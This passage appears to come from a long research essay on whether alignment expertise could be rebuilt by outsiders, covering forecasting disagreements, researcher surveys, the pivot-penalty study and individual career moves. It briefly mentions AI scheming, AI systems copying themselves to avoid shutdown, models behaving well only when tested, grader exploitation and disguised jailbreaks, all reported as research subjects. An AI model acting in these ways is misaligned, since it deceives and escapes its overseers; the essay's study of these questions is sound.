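| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Concerned participants | 25% | 20% |

Arguments probably explain only part of this small convergence. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, but three of them attributed the change to governments and the public taking AI more seriously after the release of GPT-4. Five sceptics raised their forecasts because they had changed their minds, and four lowered them.

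Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the remaining gap, since each side could list the other's main arguments in much the same terms the other side used. A few participants still thought their opponents had misunderstood them, and Rosenberg and colleagues allow that there may be a deeper kind of understanding that takes longer to reach. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result from an earlier tournament by many of the same researchers. Specialists and superforecasters discussed threats to humanity for four months without materially changing each other's views.

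The groups also mostly agreed that powerful AI was coming. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people in nearly all economically relevant mental work, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. But the sceptics expected the world to change slowly and distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. They said they would give more weight to demonstrations of dangerous abilities in AI systems. One of the best cruxes was whether METR, an organisation that tests for such abilities, or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. Learning the answer would, on average, have narrowed the gap between a typical pair of opponents only from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

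For a company retraining its engineers, this suggests that engineers who are taught threat models may understand them without being convinced by them. An engineer who distrusts theoretical arguments might do excellent work on faults that have already appeared, but be slower to look for ones nobody has seen yet. That would affect how they frame problems more than how well they solve them. However, Rosenberg and colleagues measured forecasts of catastrophe, not research ability, and most of their sceptics weren't machine learning researchers. Somebody who puts the risk at 0.1% could still do good alignment research out of curiosity, as Richard Ngo's view of hiring implies.

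### What researchers worry about

A much larger survey gives some idea of how many machine learning researchers think about alignment. For *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues emailed a survey in June and July 2024 to 99,516 people who had written AI papers. They analysed 4,260 completed responses. Their reported response rate of 7.6% counts everyone who started the survey, and about 5.3% finished it. More than three-quarters of the respondents worked in universities or research organisations.

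One question was "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The team sorted the 3,718 answers by hand into about 50 categories. The most common were malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the effect on jobs (7.1%). Alignment and control came to 4.0%, and existential risk to 3.4%. Karanam, who did most of the sorting, reports in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the figure for existential risk was about the same in universities and industry.

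O'Donovan and colleagues see these answers as a corrective to the attention that existential risk gets in the media and policy. But someone whose greatest worry is misinformation may also worry about alignment, or know a lot about it. The wording of the question also matters a lot. In 2023, the research group AI Impacts asked AI researchers for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, and Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that half of respondents gave 5% or more. A researcher could give AI Impacts that answer and still name job losses when asked by O'Donovan and colleagues, without contradiction. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part in the AI Impacts survey because he thought such questions encouraged the idea that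 AI is an existential threat.

Among researchers who thought that artificial general intelligence was inevitable, 5% named existential risk or alignment as a worry, compared with 1% of those who thought it wasn't. Some researchers may have set alignment aside because they expect a different future, not because they haven't heard of it, which fits the adversarial collaboration.

Even 4% may be enough for the survival view. O'Donovan and colleagues drew their sample from 165,226 authors. If the respondents were typical, about 6,600 of those authors would have named alignment and control as their main worry. A tenth of that number would still be about twice the 300 alignment researchers Aschenbrenner counted in 2023. But the respondents probably weren't typical, not everyone who worries about alignment wants to work on it, and some of the authors came from social science or from fields that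 only apply AI.

### Work that alignment researchers overlook

Alignment researchers may in turn be unaware of relevant work in machine learning. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes a field that trains, funds and publishes its own people, largely outside universities. In it, academics who study language models complain that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out the computations inside neural networks, reinvent existing methods.

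*Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) describes the history of mechanistic interpretability. Chris Olah introduced the term in 2020, while working on image models, to distinguish his approach from methods that highlight the important pixels in a picture. When he and others moved on to language models, academics were already studying similar questions, but the two communities had little contact. Popular introductions to mechanistic interpretability often begin their account of the literature in 2021 or 2022, several years after the academic work started.

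One example is the probe, a small model trained to read information, such as a word's grammatical role, from a larger model's internal state. Academics were using probes on language models by 2016. They soon discovered that, without proper controls, many probes seemed to find more information in random numbers than in a trained model. Even when a probe works, the larger model may not use the information the probe finds. Saphra and Wiegreffe argue that many of the same criticisms apply to the probes in recent mechanistic interpretability work and to sparse autoencoders, a popular tool for splitting a model's internal state into simpler features. Researchers have recently called for checking such features by intervening in the model, as academics had done with probes years earlier.

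Studies of individual neurons have a similar history. Academics had linked single neurons to sentiment or grammar by 2017, and critics objected that no large model could be reduced to the sum of such parts. Steering vectors, which change a model's behaviour by adding a direction to its internal state, draw partly on earlier work on arithmetic with word meanings. Saphra and Wiegreffe still credit the newer community with discoveries of its own about how components of a language model work together, and with a particular interest in neurons that respond to several unrelated concepts.

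Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) make a different criticism of research on scheming, in which an AI system secretly pursues goals its developers didn't intend. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, they compare this research with 1970s attempts to teach apes language. They think both relied too much on anecdotes, read human traits into their subjects, and lacked a strong theory. They work at the UK's AI Security Institute, so they aren't simply outsiders. In a passage that Transformer quotes, they warn of groupthink because a small, close-knit set of authors wrote most of the papers. The reward-seeking study by Højmark and colleagues addresses part of the criticism by using a causal measure, though it also came mostly from people who had worked together before.

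Some Transformer readers thought the article was out of date. One said most MATS fellows now publish at major conferences, and that the AI Security Institute had held a conference to involve academics and offered £15 million in grants. Another pointed out that many programmes now recruit outside the field's traditional circles. Others agreed with the article, including someone who runs an AI safety programme and thinks the field doesn't check its assumptions carefully enough. None gave evidence on how often alignment researchers still overlook earlier work. Publishing at conferences should help, because reviewers may recognise an old method.

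If Saphra and Wiegreffe are right, some of what looks like alignment expertise would survive the breakup of alignment teams, because academics who never belonged to one also have it. A company that lost its interpretability researchers could hire people who have studied language models for a decade and know how probes can mislead. These hires might still need to learn what an alignment team would look for inside a model, such as signs that it is behaving well only because it expects a test.

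But an insular field may also keep much of its knowledge in conversations between colleagues. In 2023 the AI researcher David Krueger listed the reasons alignment researchers outside universities gave for not publishing in ordinary machine learning venues. They said they were too busy, didn't know how to write such papers, and were already working with everyone they wanted to talk to. The last reason stops being true once a team breaks up, and by then its former members may have little in writing to leave to the engineers who replace them.

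## What happens when scientists change fields

If most alignment teams broke up, engineers who later took over the work would be changing fields. To some extent, so would former alignment researchers who returned after years away. Nobody has followed enough people through such moves to measure how much the change hurts their work. The best evidence comes from science as a whole. In *The Pivot Penalty in Research*, Hill, Yin and colleagues (2025) measured how far millions of papers departed from their authors' earlier work, and they report that the further researchers move, the less often their new papers become highly cited.

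### How far a paper moves

Hill and colleagues treat the journals that a paper cites as a record of the knowledge behind it. For each author, they compare the new paper's references with those in everything the author published over the previous three years. Pivot size is 1 minus the cosine similarity between the two:

pivot size = 1 − Σ*aⱼbⱼ* / (√Σ*aⱼ*² × √Σ*bⱼ*²)

Here *aⱼ* is the share of the earlier references that went to journal *j*, and *bⱼ* is that journal's share of the references in the new paper. Authors who cite the same journals in the same proportions have a pivot size of 0, and those who cite none of their old journals have a pivot size of 1. A paper with several authors gets the average of their pivot sizes.

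Three examples from 2020 illustrate the scale. A virologist who had studied bat viruses and the coronavirus behind MERS had a pivot size of 0.18 for a paper on isolating the COVID-19 virus. A researcher who had worked on HIV and influenza vaccines scored 0.51 for a paper on COVID-19 vaccines. Another, who had mostly modelled urban crime, scored 0.95 for a paper on forecasting the pandemic.

The crime modeller may not have needed many new skills. One of the earlier papers fitted crime data with a model in which each event makes further events more likely, and infections spread in much the same way. A large pivot therefore means an unfamiliar literature, but the work itself may be familiar. A machine learning researcher could likewise move to a distant part of alignment and still use all the same technical skills.

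### The penalty, and how much of it is about people

Hill and colleagues call a paper a hit if it ranks in the top 5% by citations for its field and year. Among 25.8 million papers, 7.4% of those with the smallest pivots were hits, compared with 2.2% of those with the largest. When researchers enter a new broad field (the database has 22), their average pivot size rises from about 0.5 to 0.7, and their chance of a hit falls by roughly 40%. Larger pivots were associated with fewer hits in 93.5% of the 153 narrower fields with enough papers to test.

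Larger pivots also did worse on measures other than citations. Nearly all preprints with the smallest pivots became published articles within five years, compared with only two-thirds of those with the largest. If the same was true of the main sample, counting unpublished work would lower the hit rate for the largest pivots from 2.2% to about 1.5%. Patents that departed further from their inventors' earlier work were worth less, judging by how the owner's share price moved on the day the patent was issued.

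Some of the gap reflects which researchers make large moves. Those whose work is going badly may change direction more often, and their papers would have attracted few citations anyway. Hill and colleagues therefore compared papers by the same person. According to Physics World's *Thinking of switching research fields?*, a researcher's low-pivot papers were 2.1% more likely to be hits and their high-pivot papers 1.8% less likely. These are almost certainly percentage points, so the gap is 3.9 points, compared with 5.2 points across all papers. In regressions on smaller samples, comparing each author's papers only with one another reduced the penalty by 32% in one case and 45% in another.

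A company that reassigns an engineer should expect something like the smaller figure, since the engineer is the same person before and after the move. The larger figure would mislead the company, particularly if it picked its best people. But most of the penalty remains within one career. It also remains when the same author publishes several papers in the same journal, so neither the author's reputation nor the journal's prestige can fully explain it.

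Recruiting people early in their careers doesn't avoid the penalty either. Hill and colleagues found it among researchers in their first three years, and within individual careers it was, if anything, larger then than after ten years.

These findings don't show how long the penalty lasts. Pivot size depends on the previous three years of work, so someone who stays in a new field for longer than that no longer counts as having moved. Hill and colleagues found similar results using an author's whole earlier record, but that method also measures the distance of each move and doesn't follow people afterwards. Dashun Wang, one of the study's leaders, told Physics World that changing direction carries a penalty "at least initially".

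An earlier study, *Become a better you* (2021), suggests the opposite over longer periods. It compared the impact of scientists' early and late papers and found that those who had changed direction most had also improved most. Both results could be right if a move lowers impact at first and raises it later. The 2021 result may also reflect that scientists whose early work had little impact had more reason to move and more room to improve. The penalty grows with distance, as the loss view predicts, but there is little evidence on whether it lasts, and some of that evidence suggests it doesn't.

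### Moves that events forced on researchers

Researchers usually choose when to change direction, so even comparing one person's work before and after a move can mislead. Someone might leave a topic because it has few good questions left, and then do poorly for reasons unrelated to the move. Hill and colleagues used 13,455 retracted papers to find researchers whom an outside event had pushed to change direction.

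A retraction makes a line of research less reliable for everyone building on it. Hill and colleagues studied researchers who had cited a paper before its retraction but had not written it. They compared them with authors who had cited other papers from the same journal and year and had been publishing at a similar rate. Among those who had cited the retracted paper more than once, average pivot size rose by 0.037 relative to the comparison group, and the hit rate fell by 0.7 percentage points.

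Dividing the second number by the first gives an estimated causal effect of about 1.9 points off the chance of a hit for each extra 0.1 of pivot size. That is around four times the drop found in the ordinary comparison within careers. Perhaps unplanned moves reduce the chance of a hit more than planned ones do, which would be a problem for a company that reassigns its staff in a hurry.

The estimate is valid only if a retraction affects later hits solely by making scientists move. But a retraction could also make other scientists lose interest in the topic, so that researchers who stayed would lose citations too. A smaller test suggests that this is a real problem. Hill and colleagues applied the same method to 843 researchers who had relied on psychology findings that later failed to replicate. They estimated that going from no pivot to a complete one lowered the chance of a hit by 112 percentage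 points, which is impossible. The margin of error was very wide, so this may be due to chance, but something other than the size of the move may also have lowered citations. A retraction can also bias the estimate in the other direction, by reducing citations to an author's earlier papers and making the later fall look smaller. The retractions are the best causal evidence available, but they are more convincing about the direction of the effect than about its size.

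#### The rush into COVID-19 research

The pandemic is closer to what might follow an alarming AI failure, because it gave scientists in many fields a sudden reason to work on one problem. Hill and colleagues compared the COVID-19 papers of 2020 with 2.63 million others from that year, according to Physics World. The papers were too new to have many citations, so the researchers judged each one by how often earlier papers in the same journal had become hits. COVID-19 papers did better than average on this measure, but they did worse the further their authors had moved from their previous work.

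Researchers tried to make up for what they lacked. COVID-19 papers had about 1.5 more authors than was usual in their fields, and unusually many of those authors had not worked together before. Larger teams and new co-authors were both associated with higher impact. But larger pivots were still associated with lower impact, whether or not the team was large, included new co-authors, or acknowledged a grant.

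This is some evidence that a company can't rely on collaborators alone to help newcomers. But a new co-author isn't necessarily an expert in the new subject. Wang recommends pairing people who switch fields with established scholars in the field they are entering, and comparing teams with and without new co-authors doesn't test that.

Larger pivots were also associated with lower impact in fewer fields for COVID-19 papers (59.5%) than for other papers from the same year (89.5%). Some fields had only a few dozen COVID-19 papers, so part of this difference is probably noise. The difference is still a reason to doubt that a penalty measured in ordinary times would apply in full during a crisis.

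The speed of the response, which produced more than 80,000 papers in a year, is somewhat encouraging for the survival view. However, some people were already studying coronaviruses when the pandemic arrived, like the virologist with the pivot size of 0.18. The equivalent for AI would be a failure while a good number of alignment teams still existed.

### One researcher and two alignment papers

How far a machine learning researcher has to move depends on the kind of alignment work. Suppose a researcher's earlier papers cite only papers from NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, three leading machine learning conferences. The researcher now writes either an empirical alignment paper, which runs experiments on models, or a conceptual one, which reasons about what could go wrong. The shares below are invented.

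| Source of the references | Earlier work | Empirical paper | Conceptual paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS | 50% | 40% | 10% |
| ICML | 30% | 30% | 0% |
| ICLR | 20% | 10% | 0% |
| One new venue | 0% | 20% | 0% |
| Forum posts | 0% | 0% | 60% |
| A philosophy journal | 0% | 0% | 30% |

For the empirical paper, the products of the matching shares add up to 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.31. The square root of the summed squares is about 0.616 for the earlier work and 0.548 for the new paper. The similarity is therefore 0.31 / (0.616 × 0.548) ≈ 0.92, so the pivot size is about 0.08.

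The conceptual paper shares only NeurIPS with the earlier work, so its sum is 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. Its similarity is 0.05 / (0.616 × 0.678) ≈ 0.12, which gives a pivot size of about 0.88. At the rates Hill and colleagues found within careers, the conceptual paper would be 3 to 4 percentage points less likely to become a hit than the empirical one, which is a large difference when only 5% of papers are hits.

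The pivot penalty gives little reason to expect difficulty in moving to empirical work, because the pivot size of 0.08 is far below the average of about 0.5 for scientists who stay in their own broad field. The same study suggests that a newcomer to conceptual work would struggle. This matches what employers told MATS about hiring Iterators and Connectors from other fields.

The empirical figure could be too reassuring, because pivot size weights each kind of knowledge by how many references it takes up. A study of reward-seeking might cite mostly ordinary machine learning, plus a few papers on how models exploit their graders, and be worthless without those few. Gathmann and Schönberg's measure of the distance between occupations has the same limitation.

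Hill and colleagues' main measure can't show whether researchers who return to alignment have kept anything that newcomers lack. After three years on other work, a former alignment researcher's old papers would drop out of the comparison, and the person would count as an outsider. Cosine similarity is also symmetrical, so a move from alignment to capabilities research is exactly as far as the move back.

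#### Conferences, forum posts and preprints

These numbers would be different in the real database because it lists each year's conference proceedings as a separate journal, which matters a great deal in machine learning. Suppose the researcher's earlier references to each conference are split equally between 2023 and 2024, and the new paper's are split equally between 2024 and 2025. Someone who cited the same conferences in the same proportions as before would have a pivot size of 0.5 without having changed fields, and the empirical paper's score would rise from 0.08 to about 0.54.

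Hill and colleagues suspect that this explains why they found no penalty in three small computing subfields, including distributed computing. They did find one in the larger areas of computer science. False pivots that come only from the calendar would blur the relationship, so the real penalty in those areas could be larger than the measured one.

The database covers journals, conference proceedings, books and preprints but not forum posts, so it would miss 60% of the conceptual paper's references. The pivot size calculated from the remaining references would be about 0.74. If the researcher published the argument as a forum post, it would not appear in the data, and a good deal of conceptual alignment work is published that way.

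### Whether citations measure useful safety work

In *Evaluation Summary and Metrics*, Kao and Reinstein (2025) summarise a review of an earlier version of the study, which they organised for The Unjournal. The single evaluator praised the study's data and broad scope, but questioned measuring distance by journals instead of fields. The evaluator also thought the study had not sufficiently explored the benefits of pivoting, and that the timing of rewards or changes in what journals prefer might explain some of the result.

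In the supplement to the published study, Hill and colleagues repeated the analysis with 154 fields in place of about 40,000 journals, and the penalty remained. It was also similar whether they counted citations over two, five or ten years, so slow recognition within a decade doesn't explain it. The benefits to everyone else are harder to determine, because a researcher who loses citations by moving may still bring in an idea that the new field needed.

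For alignment, the bigger difficulty is how well citations measure a paper's value. Citations favour work that many researchers can build on. If John Wentworth is right that alignment researchers drift towards problems where they can make visible progress, they will cite one another's work on those problems, and someone who takes up a harder one will have few readers. Hill and colleagues also compare each paper with others in its field and year, and for an alignment paper that field would probably be all of artificial intelligence. A result that mattered a great deal to twenty people in charge of training models could easily miss the top 5% by citations.

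Companies may also use safety work without citing it. If an evaluation leads a company to change how it trains a model, the evidence may be an internal document or a fault that never reaches users. Conversely, work can be heavily cited for reasons that have little to do with safety. Citation counts for RLHF work, for instance, can't separate the method's commercial value from its value for alignment.

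The low hit rate for distant moves could therefore mean that newcomers do poor work, or only that their work has a small audience. The results on preprints and patents don't depend on citations, so they make the second explanation less likely for science in general. But those results reflect the judgments of editors and investors, which, like citations, don't measure whether a paper makes AI safer.

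### Changing fields before a career begins

People who switch before they have a career have little reputation to lose and fewer habits to unlearn. Xiang, David and colleagues (2026), in *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots*, studied 171,347 PhD applications to a large American public university between 2013 and 2023. Of these, 38.5% were for a different subject from the applicant's last degree.

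The distance between two subjects was measured by comparing the words in published abstracts instead of the journals cited. The distance is 0.07 from computer hardware to theoretical computer science, 0.32 from physics to astronomy, and 0.64 from psychology to neuroscience. Applicants who switched moved an average distance of 0.305.

An applicant who moved that far was 5.3% less likely to be admitted than a similar applicant who stayed in the same field, a drop of 0.8 percentage points from an average of 15%. At any given time, the average switcher who was still enrolled was 10.7% less likely to graduate. But switchers published about as much as other students, and their papers received about as many citations.

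These losses are modest, and they would probably be smaller still for alignment. A computer science graduate who starts a PhD on language model alignment might not count as having changed fields. If the move were as large as one from hardware to theory, the estimate implies a graduation rate only about 2.6% lower. A philosophy graduate who wanted to do the same experiments would be making a much larger move.

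Xiang and colleagues give the example of physicists who moved into biology and helped to found molecular biology, which is roughly what Wentworth hopes physicists could do for alignment. They found no reliable evidence that switchers were more likely to be in the top fifth of their cohort for publications or citations. The top fifth is a broad group, so this result alone doesn't rule out a few brilliant outsiders. However, Hill and colleagues found that low-pivot papers were several times as common as high-pivot ones even among the top 0.1% of papers by citations. Outsiders sometimes transform a field, but a funder who backs people because they come from distant fields should expect fewer highly cited papers, including fewer of the most cited.

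A recommendation from someone in the new field may help. The admission penalty was about three-quarters smaller among applicants who had one, though this difference was not statistically significant on the main measure of distance, only on two others. Employers similarly told MATS that they trusted endorsements from people they knew. A recommender may persuade a committee that a newcomer is serious, or the newcomer may already have learned something by working with the recommender. The data can't be used to distinguish between these explanations.

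The study covers one university and shows only correlations. Students who were less sure what they wanted to do might be more likely both to switch subjects and to take longer to finish. The university also admitted only the switchers it thought most promising, so switching could be harder for an average applicant.

### What it costs to redirect a researcher

These figures all describe people who moved, and most scientists would rather not. In *The Elasticity of Science*, Myers (2020) estimated how much money it takes to persuade them, using the US National Institutes of Health's (NIH) calls for research on set topics. Applicants could win money set aside for a call, but might have to leave familiar work. NIH staff said they often used the calls to fund topics that had no active grants.

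Similarity to a scientist's earlier work mattered far more than money in whether they applied. According to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), being among the 1% of scientists closest to a topic had about 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile. Myers calculated that scientists would need a fourfold increase in expected funding to accept a topic one standard deviation less similar to their work. The working paper's abstract, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), put this at an extra $1 million a year, but the published abstract gives no dollar figure.

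One standard deviation isn't far. In Myers's example, for virologists who have tested a Zika vaccine in rhesus monkeys, it is roughly the difference between testing a dengue vaccine in the same animals and testing a vaccine against a monkey relative of HIV.

Redirecting machine learning researchers should cost less than redirecting biomedical scientists. Part of the cost in biomedicine is laboratory equipment, and a single piece often costs more than $100,000. An engineer who turns to alignment can keep using the same computers and most of the same software, but still needs time to learn the subject and may prefer to work on something else. A company can also assign employees to a topic, whereas the NIH could only invite scientists to apply, though employees who dislike the new topic can resign.

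The money may still be well spent. Myers found that the scientists who applied for the targeted grants were more productive, perhaps by enough to more than cover the extra cost. But the change of field may not last. ACSH, an American science advocacy group, reports in a summary of the working paper that many redirected researchers went back to their main interests once the award ended. If AI researchers behave the same way, engineers hired into alignment during a scare would tend to leave when the special funding stopped. Former alignment researchers on capabilities teams might likewise want to return to alignment, if that was their original interest.

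## Researchers who moved between alignment and other work

A few people have publicly described changing fields, and their careers can show what a particular newcomer lacked and who supplied it. Studies of thousands of scientists can't show this, though they can show that moving to a distant field usually sets a researcher back.

### A quantum computing theorist at OpenAI

In June 2022 Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who had spent two decades on quantum computing, took leave from the University of Texas at Austin to work on alignment at OpenAI. Readers of his blog had asked what it would take for him to work on alignment. In *OpenAI!*, Aaronson recalls answering that, more than money, he would need a technical question that he had an unusual angle on and might be able to answer. Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, saw the exchange and wrote to ask whether Aaronson was serious.

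OpenAI hoped that people could check a powerful AI system with a method like one from complexity theory. In 1990 theorists proved that a weak verifier can learn the answers to very hard problems by questioning an all-powerful prover it doesn't trust. For example, if White can always win at chess, a superintelligent alien could convince us of this in a short conversation, and we would need only small calculations to check. Aaronson told Filan (2023) that he was never able to make the connection to AI more than an analogy. The proof depends on first writing the claim about chess as a mathematical statement, and nobody knows how to do that for a claim like "this AI system will do what I want".

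After being stuck for a while, Aaronson asked how people were actually going to misuse GPT. This led him to watermarking, which hides a statistical signal in a model's text so that someone with a secret key can recognise it later. A language model gives each possible next word *i* a probability *pᵢ* and normally picks one at random. Aaronson's scheme uses the key and the preceding words to give each candidate a number *rᵢ* between 0 and 1, which looks random to anyone without the key. It then picks the word with the highest value of

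*rᵢ*^(1/*pᵢ*)

Suppose one word has a probability of 0.9 and an *r* of 0.6, and another has a probability of 0.1 and an *r* of 0.9. Their values are about 0.57 and 0.35, so the first word is chosen. If the *r*'s are random, each word is chosen with exactly its original probability, so the text gets no worse. But the chosen words tend to have high *r*'s. In a series of choices between two equally likely words, their average *r* would be 2/3 instead of 1/2. After 100 such choices, that gap is nearly six standard errors, so the holder of the key could be confident that the text came from the model.

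Aaronson worked out his scheme for watermarking language model output before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, so he needed less than six months to produce something useful. OpenAI never deployed it, partly because it feared losing customers to a competitor. Aaronson says in *Theory and AI Alignment* that Google DeepMind has put something extremely similar into Gemini. He told Filan that the project drew on skills he already had, such as proving bounds and finding the right way to formalise a problem. He had also hoped to help with interpretability, but progress there came from trying things out on real models, and OpenAI had hundreds of engineers who were better at that.

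Some of Aaronson's colleagues in alignment objected that they wanted to stop a superintelligence from wiping out humanity, not to stop students from cheating on term papers. He replied that watermarking raises the deeper question of whether anyone can mark an AI system so that its outputs are always recognisable. His colleagues still have a point, because a watermark mostly helps detect how people use a model that is working as intended. John Wentworth would probably see Aaronson's choice as a researcher moving to the problem that suited his tools. Meanwhile, Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, kept asking him in their weekly calls for a formal definition of what it means for an AI system to love humanity, and Aaronson had little progress to report.

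Aaronson's one-year leave became two years. In a May 2024 comment under his post *Openness on OpenAI*, he wrote that problems of the form "formalize X" are very common, while good problems already formalised are much rarer. By late 2025 he had a three-year grant to build a group in Austin that applies theoretical computer science to alignment. He said the "central difficulty" he had faced was that progress in alignment had been almost entirely empirical, and that he still had no systematic answer to what theorists could do. He invited alignment researchers to send him problems.

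One of the group's results began with a question from Paul Christiano about how hard it is to tell a random neural network from one whose outputs always include a positive number. Aaronson and an undergraduate, John Dunbar, haven't answered it, but they have shown for which kinds of random network the question makes sense. In very wide networks, outputs for different inputs become unrelated only if the function each artificial neuron computes averages to zero over normally distributed inputs.

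Aaronson's technical ability is well established, so his trouble finding suitable problems is some of the clearest evidence that problem framing is a separate skill. But his difficulty may be due more to the subject than to his being new to it. Aaronson says that papers by Christiano's organisation, the Alignment Research Center, read almost like calls for others to formalise ideas that its researchers haven't managed to.

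Christiano took Aaronson's course on quantum complexity around 2010 and later brought ideas from complexity theory into alignment, including the proposal for debate between AI systems. He had much the same mathematical tools as Aaronson, but had been interested in alignment since he was a student and had worked on it for years. Aaronson at first spent 30% of his time on quantum computing and worked mostly from Texas. The difference between them may be due more to time and interest than to any special talent for alignment.

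### Two machine learning researchers

Alex Irpan's move is closer to a company reassigning its own engineers. Irpan worked on robot learning at Google for eight years before joining Google DeepMind's safety team in July 2024. Irpan had followed AI safety for some time, expected part of the robotics experience to transfer, and planned to choose projects that used it while catching up on the rest (Irpan, 2024). The theoretical alignment work of the early 2010s had put Irpan off, but by 2024 there was plenty of experimental work to do. A colleague had decided against a similar move because research rewards specialists.

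Fifteen months later, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, reported a way to make models less easily swayed. A model may answer a question correctly until the user suggests a wrong answer, or refuse a dangerous request until someone disguises it as fiction. Irpan and colleagues trained models to respond to the altered prompt as they would to the plain one. One of their two methods came from earlier researchers and trains the model to repeat the answer it gave to the plain prompt. The new method works on the model's internal state and minimises the average of

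‖*h*(altered prompt) − *h*₀(plain prompt)‖²

where *h* is the internal state at a given layer and position, and *h*₀ is the corresponding state before training. To check that this could work, they copied the internal state from the plain prompt into a small model while it read the altered one. The model then resisted the user's wrong suggestion 86% of the time, up from 49%. After training, the two methods reduced this kind of agreement about equally, but the older method was better at stopping disguised requests.

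Much of the technique would be familiar to any machine learning researcher. Computer vision researchers, for example, had already trained networks to respond in the same way to an image and a rotated copy. Treating flattery and disguised requests as the same fault was less obvious, and any of the five authors, including Rohin Shah, could have been the one who suggested it. Irpan therefore needed at most fifteen months to do useful work within an established team, but this is little evidence of how long Irpan would have needed alone.

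Irpan put the chance of AI wrecking everything at around 2% and considered that high enough to be worth working on. Irpan was also simply interested in how to make agents choose good actions, which is close to the kind of motivation Richard Ngo looks for. Irpan added that the move to alignment work might not be permanent.

John Schulman, who co-founded OpenAI, moved in both directions within a year. In August 2024 he left for Anthropic to concentrate on alignment and return to hands-on technical work. His job at OpenAI had already included running its alignment science, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI co-founder John Schulman joins rival LLM developer Anthropic*. After about five months he left Anthropic for a start-up founded by Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer. Goldman (2025), in *OpenAI cofounder John Schulman is joining Mira Murati’s startup*, could not establish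 why he left or what his new job would be. Schulman had the skills for alignment work and had said he wanted to do it, but he still left, so a company that counts on getting people back for alignment should allow for such departures.

### A neuroscientist and a physicist with a theory of their own

Adam Shai was training rats for experiments on the visual cortex when ChatGPT's release upset most of what he believed about how intelligence works. Paul Riechers was a theoretical physicist about to take a tenure-track job in Spain. Both knew computational mechanics, a branch of physics that studies which features of the past help to predict the future. Shai raised the theory with Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, and they discussed whether they could apply it to neural networks. Gietelink Oldenziel later contacted Riechers and argued that computational mechanics was the answer to AI safety. As Shai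 and Riechers told Filan (2024), in *Adam Shai and Paul Riechers on Computational Mechanics*, both doubted at first that it would work, because the theory is about processes that unfold over time and the networks behind ChatGPT seemed to lack the necessary feedback.

The theory made a testable prediction. Suppose a hidden process with three possible states produces a sequence of symbols. Anyone trying to predict the sequence has to track the probability of each state. These three probabilities add up to 1, so they can be drawn as a point in a triangle. Each new symbol moves the point, and for some processes the points it can reach form a fractal. Shai and Riechers trained a small language model on such sequences and found the fractal in its internal state, as they explained to Mahalingam (2025) in *Understanding intelligence*.

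Paul Riechers and Adam Shai started talking in about late 2023. By September 2024 they had this result and had founded a research organisation, Simplex, so they produced useful work in less than a year. People in alignment helped them a lot, although no alignment team set the problem. Riechers learned the machine learning side as a MATS fellow in early 2024, and another AI safety organisation, PIBBSS, supported Shai for six months. Both now mentor MATS fellows, according to MATS's *Paul Riechers, Adam Shai*.

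This is the best example here of what Wentworth hopes physicists will do, because Shai and Riechers noticed that a problem in AI resembled something they already understood. Their work took them further from ordinary machine learning than watermarking took Aaronson from cryptography. The benefit for safety is still mostly a hope. They expect their theory to help researchers test interpretability methods and predict how models behave in unfamiliar situations, but Shai told Filan that applying it to the largest models would take an enormous amount of work.

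### The people who didn't succeed

People who change fields successfully are interviewed far more often than people who try and fail. Suppose that 20 of every 100 people who try to move into alignment succeed, and that half of the successes and 2% of the failures become publicly known. The public would hear of 10 successes and one or two failures, so about 86% of the known cases would be successes even though the true rate is 20%. A few known successes are therefore compatible with almost any success rate.

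Some of the missing people appear in an anonymous 2024 survey of MATS alumni. One had been applying for AI safety jobs for years and had begun to doubt that working in the field would do any good. Another said the programme had made them feel they had no place in the AI safety community, and wondered whether it was better to know. If people admitted to a selective fellowship can have this much trouble, many more of those it turned away probably do too.

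The newcomers who succeeded also had help that a dispersed field might not offer. Leike and Christiano guided Aaronson, Irpan joined a large team, and Riechers had support from MATS. Their success, like the low entry requirements in job advertisements, is therefore only weak evidence that outsiders could rebuild a field.

Breaking up alignment teams might also reduce the number of researchers who try to move into alignment. Aaronson stayed away from the field for about 15 years because he saw no problem he could make clear progress on, and Irpan waited for more experimental work. If alignment teams supplied the problems that eventually attracted them, breaking up those teams would make the field less attractive to people like them. But Aaronson mostly credits the arrival of GPT-3 and similar models, which let researchers test safety ideas on real systems and would still exist without the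 teams.

### Programmes that recruit outsiders

Recruitment programmes can count their applicants, which makes them more informative than individual stories in one respect. OpenAI's *Superalignment Fast Grants* offered $10 million for research on aligning superhuman AI systems, with applications due in February 2024. Academic labs, non-profit organisations and individuals could receive between $100,000 and $2 million, and graduate students could get a one-year fellowship worth $150,000. Applicants needed no previous alignment experience. OpenAI called alignment a solvable machine learning problem to which new researchers could make enormous contributions, which is very close to the survival view. With a minimum grant of $100,000, the money could pay for at most 100 grants, so the programme would have been a small test of that claim even if every grant had gone to a newcomer.

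The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has run a larger programme, *The Alignment Project*, with grants of up to £1 million. It invited applications both from people who knew alignment deeply and from those "just beginning to explore" it. UK AISI received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, asked 101 applicants for full proposals, and funded 60 projects in subjects including mathematics, learning theory and economics. By February 2026, when the first awards were announced, the fund had grown to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI.

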